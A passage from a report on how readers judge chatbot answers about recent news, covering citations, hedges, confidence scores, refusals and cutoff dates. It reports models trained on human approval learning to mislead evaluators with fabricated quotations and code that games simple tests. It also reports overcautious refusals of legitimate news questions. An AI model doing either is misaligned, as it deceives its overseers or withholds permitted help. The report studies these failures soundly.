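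The disagreement hardly matters for news that a reader hasn't heard. When *K* is 0, the reader has no knowledge to consult, so the order makes no difference and both formulas give 65%.

People also seem to rely on an AI system most when they are least sure themselves, according to a 2022 study of AI-assisted decisions. *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence*, a teaching column from the Association for Psychological Science, applies this finding to confident chatbot answers. The study did not involve people reading the news, but someone asking about an unfamiliar event is in much the same position.

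Readers who try to check a recent event may also find few independent accounts. Zhang and colleagues scored answers from 0 to 1 on how well search results supported them and how consistently a model repeated them. The average was 0.79 for questions about settled knowledge and 0.64 for questions about events since 2024. Longer answers may explain part of the gap, because the score adds up the support for every claim and the answers about settled knowledge were nearly twice as long. They also warn that true breaking news can look unverified because few sources have covered it yet. A reader who finds no confirmation therefore can't tell whether a detail is invented or just new.

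Finding a claim on many pages can also mislead readers. If ten websites reprint one mistaken report about Port Ellery, a reader sees the same claim ten times but has only one source. Hassan and Barber showed people trivia statements up to 27 times and found that people rated statements as truer when they had seen them more often.

### Why checking a few details seldom works

Careful readers often check two or three facts and trust the rest if those are right. This gives less protection than it seems to. Suppose that a chatbot's answer contains 20 details, each with a 97% chance of being right, and that errors occur independently. The chance of at least one error is

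$$1 - 0.97^{20} \approx 0.46$$

so 46% of such answers contain an error. If exactly one detail is wrong and the reader checks three at random, the chance of finding it is 3/20, or 15%.

| Details checked, out of 20 | Chance of finding a single wrong detail | Chance that an error remains if every checked detail is right |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0% | 46% |
| 3 | 15% | 40% |
| 10 | 50% | 26% |
| 18 | 90% | 6% |

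Finding no errors in the details checked is weak evidence that the rest are correct, as the last column shows. Confirming three details lowers the chance of a remaining error only from 46% to 40%.

Real errors aren't spread evenly, so a reader who knows where to look can do better. If the mistake is one of the five most obscure figures, checking three of those five will find it 60% of the time. But the easiest details to check are the ones that many pages mention, which a model is also more likely to get right. A reader could quickly confirm that Whitlock was mayor and took office in 2022, and the reply may then seem verified even though the 53.8% figure hasn't been checked.

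### Citations that readers don't check

Links to sources should make answers easier to check, but the linked pages often haven't supported the claims. Bower and colleagues summarise a 2023 study of AI search engines by Liu, Zhang and Liang, which found that answers often looked fluent and informative but frequently contained unsupported statements and inaccurate citations. More recent audits of news answers still found sourcing to be the most common problem.

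In an experiment with 4,927 American adults, Li and Aral tested how links affect trust. Participants saw answers collected from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions on public affairs, such as whether more gun control leads to less crime. Some answers had no references, some had valid clickable references, and some had clickable references that were broken, irrelevant or invented.

References increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them. The increase was about the same whether or not the references were valid. It was larger among people without a college degree and among those who had not worked in technology.

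People who saw references also clicked more and spent longer on the results than people who saw the AI answer without references. So the links prompted some of them to look further, but evidently not enough to make bad references less persuasive. The effect also varied by subject and was statistically significant for only three of the nine questions, those on jobs replaced by AI, civilian oversight of the police, and inflation.

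Readers who trust an answer with a broken link may still be right about the answer itself, because the accompanying text was the same in both versions. Their mistake is treating the link as evidence without knowing what it supports. For news, this could mislead readers if Forum AI's 2026 audit is right that answers with the strongest-looking citations were the most likely to contain buried errors.

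### Training that makes errors harder to catch

So far, these explanations have treated the chatbot's errors as fixed and looked at the reader. But developers train chatbots partly on human approval, and that can change which errors remain. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this directly. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

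Wen and colleagues compared the same models before and after training on approval. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had the passage and three minutes to judge the answer, and earned $3 for a correct judgement or $1.50 for a wrong one. In the programming task, they had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run their own tests.

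| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reading, reward based on judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward based on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models were barely more accurate, but people approved their answers more often. Before training, the arguments for wrong answers sometimes contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, they were more consistent, and their fabricated evidence was more convincing. In one case, a model backed a wrong answer with invented quotations full of economic statistics, and an evaluator gave the statistics as a reason for agreeing.

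The programming task comes closest to the spot checks that readers make. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. Wrong programs from the original model typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but after training, some passed every test evaluators tried. The 15% calculated above assumes that readers check at random. If training removes the errors people usually look for and leaves the others, their usual checks will catch fewer than that.

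Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding actual correctness, and those models' wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that rewarding approval caused the problem, rather than further training itself.

The models were small by current standards, with about 7 billion parameters, and neither task was about news. Companies also train their chatbots on tasks with checkable answers, which should limit the effect. But details of recent events are among the harder things for raters to check, so raters could easily approve inaccurate answers about them.

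### Are readers careless, or does checking cost too much?

Readers may miss invented details partly because they don't pay enough attention. Li and Aral found that people who trusted AI answers more spent less time evaluating them, though this is only a correlation. According to Ye and colleagues, studies have also reduced the illusory truth effect by asking people to judge accuracy when they first read a statement.

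But more effort doesn't help much. Financial incentives reduced the Moses illusion by only 16%. In *Judging fast and slow*, time pressure didn't strengthen the illusory truth effect, even for statements about common knowledge, although the researchers had expected it to. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, evaluators used their full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after the model's training. On programs, they spent slightly longer after the training (558 seconds against 540) and still made more mistakes.

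The time it takes to check details explains more of what ordinary readers do. If each detail is 97% likely to be right, a reader has to check about 33 details, on average, to find one error, which takes more than an hour at two minutes per detail. Few people would spend an hour to correct one figure about Port Ellery's mayor, and it's hard to call them careless for that. A reporter about to publish the figure has a much better reason to check it.

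The effort of checking can't be the whole explanation either. In the Moses experiments, people already knew the right name and needed only a moment's thought to check it, yet they still missed about half of the errors. Readers don't consider checking a detail until something makes them doubt it, and a plausible detail in a well-written answer gives them little reason to.

The effort of checking probably matters more for recent events than it did in those experiments, because the reader has to search for the answer instead of remembering it, and the search may not settle the question. None of these experiments varied how long a check takes, so they can't show how many more errors readers would catch if checking were quicker.

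## Do hedges, refusals and confidence scores help people judge an answer?

Checking would take less effort if readers knew which answers to check. In experiments, first-person hedges and links to real sources have come closest to showing them which ones. Confidence scores and highlighted words haven't reliably helped, and refusals prevent errors but annoy people. None of these experiments used questions about the news, so applying their results to recent events is an inference.

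Microsoft (2024) defines appropriate reliance on AI as accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones. By that standard, a good signal lowers the share of wrong answers people accept without lowering the share of right ones they accept.

Three experiments allow this comparison. All used yes-or-no questions and prepared AI answers, half of them wrong. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedges on medical questions with 404 people. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations and sources on trivia with 308 people. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested scores and highlighting on medical questions with 192 people. "Accepted" in the table means the participant's final answer matched the AI's.

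| Signal | Year | Wrong answers accepted, without and with the signal | Right answers accepted, without and with the signal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First-person hedges | 2024 | 67% → 52% | 89% → 90% |
| Impersonal hedges | 2024 | 67% → 60% | 89% → 89% |
| Explanation | 2025 | 78% → 83% | 67% → 78% |
| Sources | 2025 | 78% → 68% | 67% → 73% |
| Explanation and sources | 2025 | 78% → 77% | 67% → 80% |
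| Score for the whole answer | 2026 | 52% → 55% | 83% → 77% |
| Scores for reasoning steps | 2026 | 52% → 52% | 83% → 82% |
| Highlighted words | 2026 | 52% → 57% | 83% → 89% |

Only the first-person hedges and the sources clearly led people to accept fewer wrong answers without also accepting fewer right ones. Several of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

### First-person and impersonal hedges

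In the 2024 experiment, participants answered eight medical questions and could search the web. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, with links they could follow. These answers came from Microsoft's Copilot. One of the three groups saw no hedges. In the other two, half of the AI answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems…").

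First-person hedges lowered overall agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8%. Impersonal hedges lowered it to 77.6%, a drop that could be due to chance. Agreement didn't differ significantly between the two hedged groups, so the evidence that first-person wording works better is weaker than it first appears.

The results within each group complicate the comparison further, because impersonal hedges reduced agreement more than first-person hedges did. Participants who saw impersonal hedges agreed with 84.7% of the unhedged answers and 70.9% of the hedged ones. For participants who saw first-person hedges, the figures were 79.5% and 73.4%.

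The first-person wording also seems to have made people warier of answers without hedges. When the AI gave a wrong answer with no hedge, participants in the first-person group still answered correctly 44% of the time, compared with 33% in both the impersonal group and the group that saw no hedges. Participants' comments fit this reading. About 21% of those who saw first-person hedges blamed the AI's own limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw impersonal hedges. The impersonal group more often blamed hard questions or conflicting information. But this part of the analysis was exploratory, and the pattern may not hold up.

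If it does, a first-person hedge on the invented 53.8% might also make a reader more suspicious of Whitlock's title, even if the chatbot stated the title without a hedge.

Kim and colleagues assigned the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. The benefit must have come from making people more careful. When an answer carried a first-person hedge, participants reported using it less often (57% against 73%) and searching the internet more often (34% against 23%). But random hedges also made people less likely to accept right answers. Participants accepted 95% of right answers without an impersonal hedge and 83% of those with one. Hedges that tracked the model's confidence might do better, as the matched-wording analysis by Steyvers and colleagues suggests.

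Participants without any AI answers did best overall, with 74.2% right, against 72.8% with first-person hedges and 63.9% with no hedges. However, this AI was wrong half the time. If *r* is the share of people who are right when the AI is right, *w* is the share who are right when it is wrong, and *e* is its error rate, overall accuracy is

$$(1-e)\,r + e\,w$$

If *r* and *w* stayed the same with a better AI that had an error rate of 10%, people would be right 83% of the time with unhedged answers, 86% with first-person hedges and 77% without AI. Under the same assumption, unhedged answers would make people less accurate than having no AI once the error rate passed about 25%, and answers with first-person hedges would do so once it passed about 42%. These thresholds are rough because real users would probably change how much they relied on the AI as it improved.

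The exact phrase matters too. Zhou and colleagues tested how often people relied on answers to trivia questions that began with different expressions. They relied on "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, "I'm pretty sure it's" 52%, "I'm pretty certain it's" 80% and "I am certain it's" 96%. (Every published percentage is a multiple of four, which would fit 25 judgements per phrase. The gap between "pretty sure" and "pretty certain" would then be only seven judgements.)

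"I'm not sure" nearly eliminated reliance in that experiment, but in the medical one people still agreed with 73% of the answers that had a first-person hedge. Agreement is a looser measure, since people can reach the AI's answer on their own. The medical answers also continued with a full explanation and links, which may have outweighed a few words of doubt at the start. *Rel-A.I* (2024) reports that people's reliance on the same phrase depends on its context. A hedge may therefore reduce reliance less before a long, detailed news answer than before a bare name.

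Microsoft, where four of the five researchers behind the 2024 experiment worked, now includes first-person hedges in its design guidance for AI products. In it, the company warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and tells developers to test them with their own users.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

For the 2025 experiment, Kim and colleagues chose 12 questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. The wrong answers therefore sounded more plausible than the right ones, which is why the table shows people accepting them more often when the answers came with no explanation or sources.

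Explanations made people more likely to accept any answer. One participant wrote that one-sentence answers "felt incomplete", and 28 participants said they departed from the AI's answer when it gave no explanation. A model can explain a false claim as easily as a true one, so the presence of an explanation is a poor guide to whether the answer is correct.

Sources worked better, although 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, against 24% for those who had links but didn't click. That is a modest gain, given that the sources they opened were accurate. The people who clicked may also have been more careful to begin with.

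In a pilot study for *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 21 people evaluated AI recommendations, including one with a factual error that contradicted its supporting source. Only one person identified the error, which is another reason to have modest expectations of hedges, refusals and confidence scores.

The links in the 2025 experiment were also unusually good, all leading to real, relevant pages that were generally accurate. In Li and Aral's experiment, by contrast, broken and invented references raised trust about as much as valid ones. Sources on a news answer can therefore help readers who open them, but they can also make a wrong answer seem more credible to readers who don't.

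Whether to give sources alone or with an explanation depends partly on how often the chatbot is wrong. By the formula above, if a chatbot had a 10% error rate, people would be right 69% of the time with sources alone and 74% with both. People would be right more often with sources alone only if the error rate passed about 43%. But sources alone led people to accept fewer wrong answers (68% against 77%), so a developer who considers a false belief much worse than a missed true one might still prefer them.

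Some wrong answers contradicted themselves. The answer about Brazil began with "yes" and then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at roughly half. Another listed skin as containing more water than the lungs, then gave water contents of 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. People accepted 70% of these contradictory answers, compared with 83% of wrong answers with consistent explanations.

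The contradictions helped, but most people still accepted an answer that its own text disproved. The evidence is also limited, because only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction. These answered different questions from the consistent explanations, so the questions may explain part of the difference. No right answer contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether a contradiction would also lead readers to reject a right answer.

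Kim and colleagues suggest software that finds and highlights contradictions. It might catch a news answer that gives two different death tolls, but it would miss an invented vote share that conflicts with nothing else in the reply.

### Confidence scores and highlighted words

Villavicencio and colleagues used the same kind of medical question and compared three ways of showing the model's uncertainty. One group of participants saw a single percentage for the whole answer. A second group saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. A third group saw the answer with uncertain words shaded red, darker for greater uncertainty. A fourth group saw the same answers with no uncertainty information.

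Highlighting words raised overall agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. It raised agreement with right and wrong answers by almost the same amount, so people became more trusting without becoming better at judging. (The increase only just reached statistical significance, and the researchers made many comparisons, so it could be a fluke.)

Scores for reasoning steps, shown in a diagram, didn't change how often people agreed with the answer, but people checked it less. The chance of clicking a link fell from 56% to 32%, and the chance of searching the web fell from 34% to 25%. The researchers suggest that people used the diagram as a substitute for outside evidence. One participant said the tool had already summarised the key information. If the same happened with a news answer, a diagram of the model's reasoning could discourage readers from checking the sources that might reveal an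 outdated fact.

A single score for the whole answer didn't significantly change agreement or overall checking. Both this score and the scores for reasoning steps made participants less confident in their own answers. Lower confidence isn't necessarily bad, since people without scores rated their confidence at 4.25 out of 5 but got only about two-thirds of the questions right.

No display significantly changed accuracy, which ranged from 61.7% with a single score to 65.7% with no uncertainty information. The researchers chose the number of participants, 48 per group, to detect medium-sized effects, so the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit.

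In an earlier experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues (2023) found that colour-coded confidence in AI search answers helped people catch errors. Why did the colours help there but not on the medical questions?

The quality of the confidence estimates is one likely reason. Villavicencio and colleagues left their estimates uncorrected to show people the kind of signals current models produce. Some participants noticed that the AI's certainty didn't always match the quality of its answers. Kim and colleagues, reviewing Spatharioti's experiment and two others, concluded that signals of doubt are most promising when the underlying estimates are well calibrated.

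The effect of colouring could also depend on the task. It should help most when the doubtful word is the fact the reader needs, such as a number in a search result. But the answer to a difficult medical question may depend on several sentences, and one red word doesn't show whether the conclusion is wrong. Some participants called the highlighting an "attention guide", while others called it "visual noise".

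The medical participants were also fairly sceptical even without a signal, accepting 52% of the wrong answers, compared with 67% in the 2024 experiment. Nearly all had a university degree, and the page showed a search panel next to each answer, so there was less overreliance for a signal to correct. Nobody seems to have tested both displays on the same questions, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered most. If the task mattered most, highlighting may work better for vote shares and dates than it did for medical advice.

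### How a poor signal can mislead

The score behind the red shading shows what can go wrong. For a word that the model splits into *n* tokens with probabilities *p<sub>i</sub>*, the uncertainty was

$$u = 1 - \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i\right)$$

Suppose the model writes 53.8% as the tokens "53" and "8", each with a probability of 0.2, and the software ignores the punctuation. The score is 0.80, so the invented figure would be dark red. If the model gives "Whitlock" a probability of 0.95 in a single token, the score is 0.05 and the outdated name stays almost unmarked. A reader could reasonably conclude that only the number needs checking.

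Shading of low-probability words can also appear where nothing is wrong. A model may split its probability between "won" and "took" because both would fit, and the low probability of either word is not evidence about who became mayor.

Missing warnings do harm when readers take them as reassurance. Suppose that readers accept 80% of all answers when there is no warning system. Once there is one, they accept 50% of the answers with a warning and 90% of those without. If a share *f* of answers carries a warning, the share accepted is

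$$0.5f + 0.9(1-f)$$

The table applies this to wrong and right answers separately, with made-up rates for three warning systems.

| Warning system | Wrong answers with a warning | Right answers with a warning | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0% | 0% | 80% | 80% |
| Well informed | 80% | 10% | 58% | 86% |
| Random | 30% | 30% | 78% | 78% |
| Overconfident | 10% | 2% | 86% | 89% |

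A warning from the overconfident system is good evidence of a problem, because warnings appear five times as often on wrong answers as on right ones. But warnings are so rare that most wrong answers have none, and readers accept more of these than they would if the system never gave warnings. The highlighted words in the medical experiment may have had the same effect, as agreement with both right and wrong answers rose by about six points.

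A system that flags most invented figures could still be overconfident about names and titles that have changed since its training cutoff, so a developer would have to test it on questions about recent events.

### Refusals

A refusal prevents people from accepting a wrong answer, but it also withholds any right answer the model would have given. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, studied how people react to this trade-off. They showed 599 Americans 18 general-knowledge questions with prepared replies. One group got nine correct answers and nine hallucinations. For the other groups, two or four of the replies were refusals, with or without a reason. Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5, and also rated the accuracy of the replies that weren't refusals.

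Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, less with hallucinations and least with refusals. Their average ratings, inferred from the published figures, were roughly 3.8, 3.0 and 1.4. They also rated hallucinations as less accurate than correct answers.

These results don't show that people knowingly prefer falsehoods. Accuracy ratings averaged about 3.9 for correct answers and 3.1 for hallucinations. The hallucination rating was a little above the middle of the scale, so many participants probably thought those answers might be right. They weren't told which answers were false before rating them, and they never had to choose between a false answer and a refusal. They also had no personal stake in the questions, so a false answer had no consequences for them.

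Explaining a refusal helped when refusals were rare. When two of the 18 replies were refusals, adding that the AI had found too little information, or conflicting information, raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. With four refusals, it rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be chance. Even when refusals were rare and explained, they scored about a point lower than hallucinations.

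People didn't believe a chatbot's answers more when it declined other questions, although declining might be expected to make it seem more careful. Participants rated the answers as equally accurate whether or not the chatbot declined others, and they didn't think it was more confident in them when it did.

But the participants may have been right. Excluding refusals, half of the answers in every group were false, so the AI that refused some questions was no more accurate when it did answer than the one that never refused. The experiment shows that people don't automatically give a chatbot credit for refusing, but not whether they would learn to trust one whose refusals removed most of its errors.

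The refusals also made no significant difference to a combined rating of the AI's competence, trustworthiness and usefulness. But people with a strong desire for definite answers preferred the AI that never refused. They were also less able to tell hallucinations from correct answers, so they may be among the people who most need the refusals.

Too many refusals would still make a chatbot useless. Nahar and colleagues cite a test called HalluLens, in which a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had the lowest hallucination rate on the questions it attempted but refused 57% of those it should have answered. But the questions in their own experiment were about ordinary topics such as health and geography, where a refusal may look like incompetence. People might be more forgiving if a chatbot declined to report the result of yesterday's election, though the experiment did not test this.

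### Training on user satisfaction

These results are a warning for developers who train models on users' ratings. Suppose that a developer used the satisfaction scores from the refusal experiment as the reward. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, guessing would earn an average of

$$3.8p + 3.0(1-p)$$

while an unexplained refusal would earn about 1.2. Guessing wins even when *p* is 0, because a certain falsehood still earns 3.0. A reason raises the reward for a rare refusal to 1.9, which isn't nearly enough. To make refusal the better choice whenever the model is less than 50% sure, the developer would have to deduct about three points for each false answer. That requires someone to find out which answers are false, and users' ratings alone don't supply that information.

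Refusals made little difference to how users rated the chatbot as a whole after a long conversation, so a reward based on those ratings would be different. But it would also give the model little guidance about which questions to refuse.

The other experiments contain similar conflicts between what people liked and what helped them:

- First-person hedges gave the greatest improvement in accuracy, but they lowered people's willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5. With impersonal hedges, which did less for accuracy, it was 3.36.
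- Explanations raised people's ratings of how well the AI had justified its answer by about the same amount whether the answer was right or wrong. With an explanation and no sources, the average was 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones.
- Zheng and colleagues had an AI assistant ask some of their 180 participants two questions about their preferences before recommending, say, an apartment or a pair of earbuds. These participants were more satisfied, yet they spent less time reviewing the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including ones that broke a stated requirement.

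A developer who looked only at satisfaction ratings would favour long explanations and friendly questions and drop first-person hedges. Each choice would raise the ratings but could leave users with more errors.

Showing people sources may be a partial remedy. In the justification ratings, when participants saw sources as well as an explanation, right answers scored 5.99 and wrong ones 5.44, a gap of 0.55 instead of 0.01. Ratings from people who see good sources therefore partly reflect accuracy. The gap is still small, so developers would need to check the facts separately and reward accuracy directly. For news, they would also have to repeat those checks as the facts change, because an answer rated highly in April could be false by September.

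## What has been tried to show users how up to date an answer is?

An answer can be right in April and false by September, so users need to know how old its information is. Developers have tried warnings, cutoff dates, caveats, links and banners. Most of these show when the training text ended or whether the chatbot searched, not how old a particular fact is. Confidence scores are a poor substitute, because the uncertainty measures that Elbadry and colleagues tested were close to chance at detecting facts that had changed.

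| Signal | What the user sees | What it depends on | Where it has appeared | Nearest test with readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing notice | A line warning that the assistant can make mistakes | Nothing about the particular answer | ChatGPT and other chatbots | A similar warning, on general knowledge |
| Declared cutoff | A date in the documentation | The developer's account of the training text | OpenAI's and Anthropic's pages | – |
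| Caveat in the reply | "As of my last update" or similar | The cutoff date and the developer's instructions | Claude and others | Hedges without dates, on medical questions |
| Search indicator | A label or list of sources | Whether the software ran a search | ChatGPT and others | – |
| Dated link | A publication date beside the source | The date given by the page | News results in search engines | Links without dates, on trivia |
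| Double-check highlighting | Coloured sentences | A comparison with Google Search | Google's chatbot | Colour-coded confidence, on search answers |
| Redirect | A banner, an outside link or live data | The topic of the question | Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini | Plain refusals, on general knowledge |

(A dash means that none of the reader experiments described so far tested anything similar.) None of those experiments tested whether a signal helps people recognise an outdated answer. Companies may have run such tests privately.

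### Notices and cutoff dates

A standing notice is the same under every answer, so it can't help a reader decide which answers to check. It also doesn't mention time, so readers can't tell from it that the claim "Dana Whitlock is the mayor" needs a newer source.

A declared cutoff does mention time, but the user has to find the right page and know which model wrote the answer. Identifying the model can be hard. According to Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian-language page that reproduces the standing instructions for Claude Opus 5, users can switch models mid-conversation, so earlier replies may correctly give a different cutoff. The company's safety software also sends some questions meant for Claude Fable 5 to Opus 5, so a user who had looked up Fable's cutoff would have the date for the wrong model.

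Even a correct cutoff date can mislead readers, because a model's knowledge may drop off in steps, as Claude Sonnet 4's did. Someone who knew only its declared cutoff of January 2025 would trust an answer about mid-2024 as much as one about 2022. Two dates, for the first and last drops, would describe that model better.

A cutoff also applies equally to every fact, although some facts can't go out of date. Whitlock's share of the 2022 vote will always be 61%, but her title could change at any election. A reader needs to know when someone last confirmed that she was mayor, and a date for the whole model doesn't provide that.

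### Caveats in the reply

A chatbot can put the date in the answer itself. The common phrase "as of my last update" does this badly because it doesn't give the date of the update. "As of April 2026, the mayor was Dana Whitlock" is much better. It remains true even if she loses the June election, and it lets readers work out how much could have changed since then.

Developers can ask for such wording in the system prompt, text that their software places before each conversation. In the entry dated 9 November 2026, Anthropic gives Opus 5 a reliable cutoff of the end of May 2026. It instructs the model to answer questions about current officeholders with its latest information, note that this may be outdated and point the user to web search. If a user mentions a later event that the model can't look up, the model should neither confirm nor deny it. A model that followed such an instruction would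 not have replied "That didn't happen" about Maduro's capture.

The instructions also tell Opus 5 to mention its cutoff only when it is relevant and to keep disclaimers brief. This is sensible, because a caveat on every reply would be just another standing notice, but it relies on the model to recognise which facts can change.

Anthropic's *System prompts* includes only one version of the prompt, used for some chats with web search turned off. The company doesn't publish the versions used when search is on, and its prompt updates don't apply to products that other companies build on Claude through its programming interface. The published prompt therefore shows what Anthropic wants in some conversations, but not what happens in most conversations or how often the model follows the prompt.

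### Giving the model the dates it needs

A model needs today's date and its training cutoff to write a useful caveat about how current its answer is. It can't be relied on to supply either correctly, and may place its cutoff too early. Anthropic added the cutoff date to Claude's system prompt as part of its work on the 2024 elections. Simon Willison, a software developer who analyses these prompts, writes that almost every provider's prompt includes the current date.

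Developers sometimes have to put recent news in the prompt. Willison reports that the prompt for Claude 4.6 included the fact that Donald Trump was president and the date of his inauguration. Without this, the model would answer that he was not president, because its training text ended too early and contained his false claim to have won in 2020. Anthropic dropped the line for Claude 4.7, whose reliable cutoff is January 2026.

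The Opus 5 prompt has a more careful version of the same fix. It describes how Anthropic suspended two models in June 2026 to comply with US export controls and restored them on 1 July. It also tells Claude that these events came after its training text, that things may have developed since, and that it should search for newer information if it can. This fix only works for facts that someone at Anthropic thinks to add, which are unlikely to include the mayor of Port Ellery.

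In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much it helps to give the date to five models acting as personal assistants. In a typical task, a user had booked a health check for 6 May, and the saved notes included advice to fast and go to bed early. The user came back on 5 June and asked how to plan the evening. The notes didn't show whether the check had taken place, so the assistant should have stopped preparing for it without assuming it had happened.

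The researchers kept the conversation the same and changed only the date and how the model could learn it. In the basic version, the model could call a clock. The four of five models that showed their reasoning did so in 94% of the basic tasks. Yet of the 92 answers that were written after the appointment date and followed a clock reading, 42 still treated the appointment as upcoming. The table compares the basic version with three ways of supplying more information.

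| Information supplied | Matched pairs | Stale advice, clock available | Stale advice, information supplied |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Today's date in the user's message | 118 | 71 (60%) | 28 (24%) |
| A clock reading already in the conversation | 124 | 73 (59%) | 32 (26%) |
| Both dates, and whether the appointment has passed | 123 | 73 (59%) | 0 (0%) |

Giving the models today's date removed more than half of the errors, and telling them that the appointment had passed removed all of them. The models could do the date arithmetic, but in 116 of 346 answers they told the user to prepare even though their visible reasoning stated that the date had passed. The newest DeepSeek model never did this, while its predecessor did it in 58 of 87 cases, so the problem may be less common in newer models.

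When the conversation already contained a clock reading, stale advice rose from 18 of 93 answers after 30 days to 30 of 93 after 120 days, so a longer gap didn't make the old appointment easier to recognise as past. Su and colleagues suggest that the chatbot reads words such as "tonight" and "tomorrow" in the old notes as relative to the new date.

Removing the stale advice may have introduced another error. When the models were given information showing that the appointment had passed, 54% of their answers contained wording associated with its completion, though nothing showed that the user had attended. The count is rough because it includes hedged mentions such as "if you've had the check". A news chatbot told that Port Ellery's election was over might stop calling Whitlock the mayor and invent a winner.

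The tasks were synthetic and in Chinese, another language model judged most of the answers, and no human users took part. The best method is also the hardest to apply to news. The researchers' software had the date of the appointment, but a chatbot's software seldom has a record of when a fact in its training text went out of date. A calendar could supply the dates of scheduled elections and the ends of terms, but not those of deaths and resignations.

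### Search labels, dated links and double-checking

A label such as "Searched the web" shows that the software looked for pages, but not how old those pages were or whether the model used them correctly. *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist, 2025) gives examples of both problems from the BBC and EBU's audit. Copilot's answer about bird flu described a vaccine trial in Oxford as under way and cited a BBC page from 2006. In another answer, Copilot said NATO had 30 members and left out Sweden. It had accurately reported what its source said, but the source was a 2023 article that was out of date by 2025.

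In May 2025, ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope, although the page it cited reported that he had died and that Leo XIV had succeeded him. A label showing that ChatGPT had searched the web would have been accurate, and even a recent date beside the link would have made the error look more credible.

Dated links would still have helped with the other two answers. Anyone who saw "2006" beside a claim about a current trial would have good reason to doubt it without opening the page. Publication dates are therefore among the easier signals to check, provided the software finds the right one. The date on a page may be when it was first published, last edited or copied by a program, and an article updated this morning can contain a paragraph from last year. The most useful date would be when the specific claim was last known to be true.

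Outdated passages misled the models in *HoH* even though the models received the dates, so giving dates only to the model may not be enough. Readers might use the dates better, or they might ignore them, as most participants ignored the links in the trivia experiment by Kim and colleagues.

In 2023, Google gave Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, a button that compared the sentences in a finished answer with Google Search results. A sentence turned green if Search found similar content, and orange if it found different content or nothing relevant.

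This could work well for a fabricated detail such as the 53.8% figure, since no page would support it. But "Dana Whitlock is the mayor" could easily turn green because it matches four years of pages, and a true report from this morning could turn orange because few pages have covered it yet. A recency check would have to compare the answer with the newest reliable page rather than everything Search can find.

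### Sending people elsewhere

For elections, developers sometimes send users to sources that others keep up to date. For the 2024 elections, Anthropic showed a pop-up linking to TurboVote, a voting-information service from the non-profit Democracy Works. Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* describes similar banners for 2026, which accompany Claude's ordinary reply and include a warning about the model's own information. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* announced live vote counts from the Associated Press on election night in the United States and Brazil, along with voting information from Democracy Works.

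These designs work without the model having to estimate how old its knowledge is. A live vote count comes from an organisation that updates it, so the answer doesn't depend on what the model learned in training. But each arrangement is limited to the topics and places its partners cover. Port Ellery's June election came before OpenAI's election-night service, which was due to begin in the autumn.

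Anthropic also tested whether questions about the midterms triggered a search. Its *Election safeguards update* describes more than 600 prompts, made by wording over 200 questions three ways each. Claude Opus 4.7 searched for 92% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 95%, which leaves roughly 50 and 30 prompts without a search. These figures show that a search usually started, but not what it found, so they don't establish the company's conclusion that users consistently reach up-to-date information. The published examples also all contain "2026", which makes the need for a search clearer than it would be in a question about a mayor with no date.

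Other companies have withheld answers altogether. In 2024, Google restricted Gemini's replies to election questions and pointed users to Google Search. Such filters can also block ordinary news by mistake. The EBU toolkit lists refusing to answer legitimate news questions as a failure in its own right. In one example, Copilot declined to explain a criminal case against a doctor in Norway, calling the topic "off-limits", although the case was among the country's biggest news stories.

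A refusal with a good link is probably more useful than one without, because it gives the user somewhere else to look. Nahar and colleagues compared refusals with and without reasons, but none of the refusals included a link.

### Lowering confidence as evidence ages

Another approach is to calculate how much an old source is still worth. Syed, Silaghi and colleagues (2026), in *Chronofy*, propose a system that gives each piece of evidence a value that falls with time:

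$$V = q\,e^{-\beta\,\Delta t}$$

Here *q* is the reliability of the source, from 0 to 1, *Δt* is the age of the evidence, and *β* sets how fast that kind of fact goes out of date. A half-life of *h* days corresponds to *β* = ln 2 / *h*.

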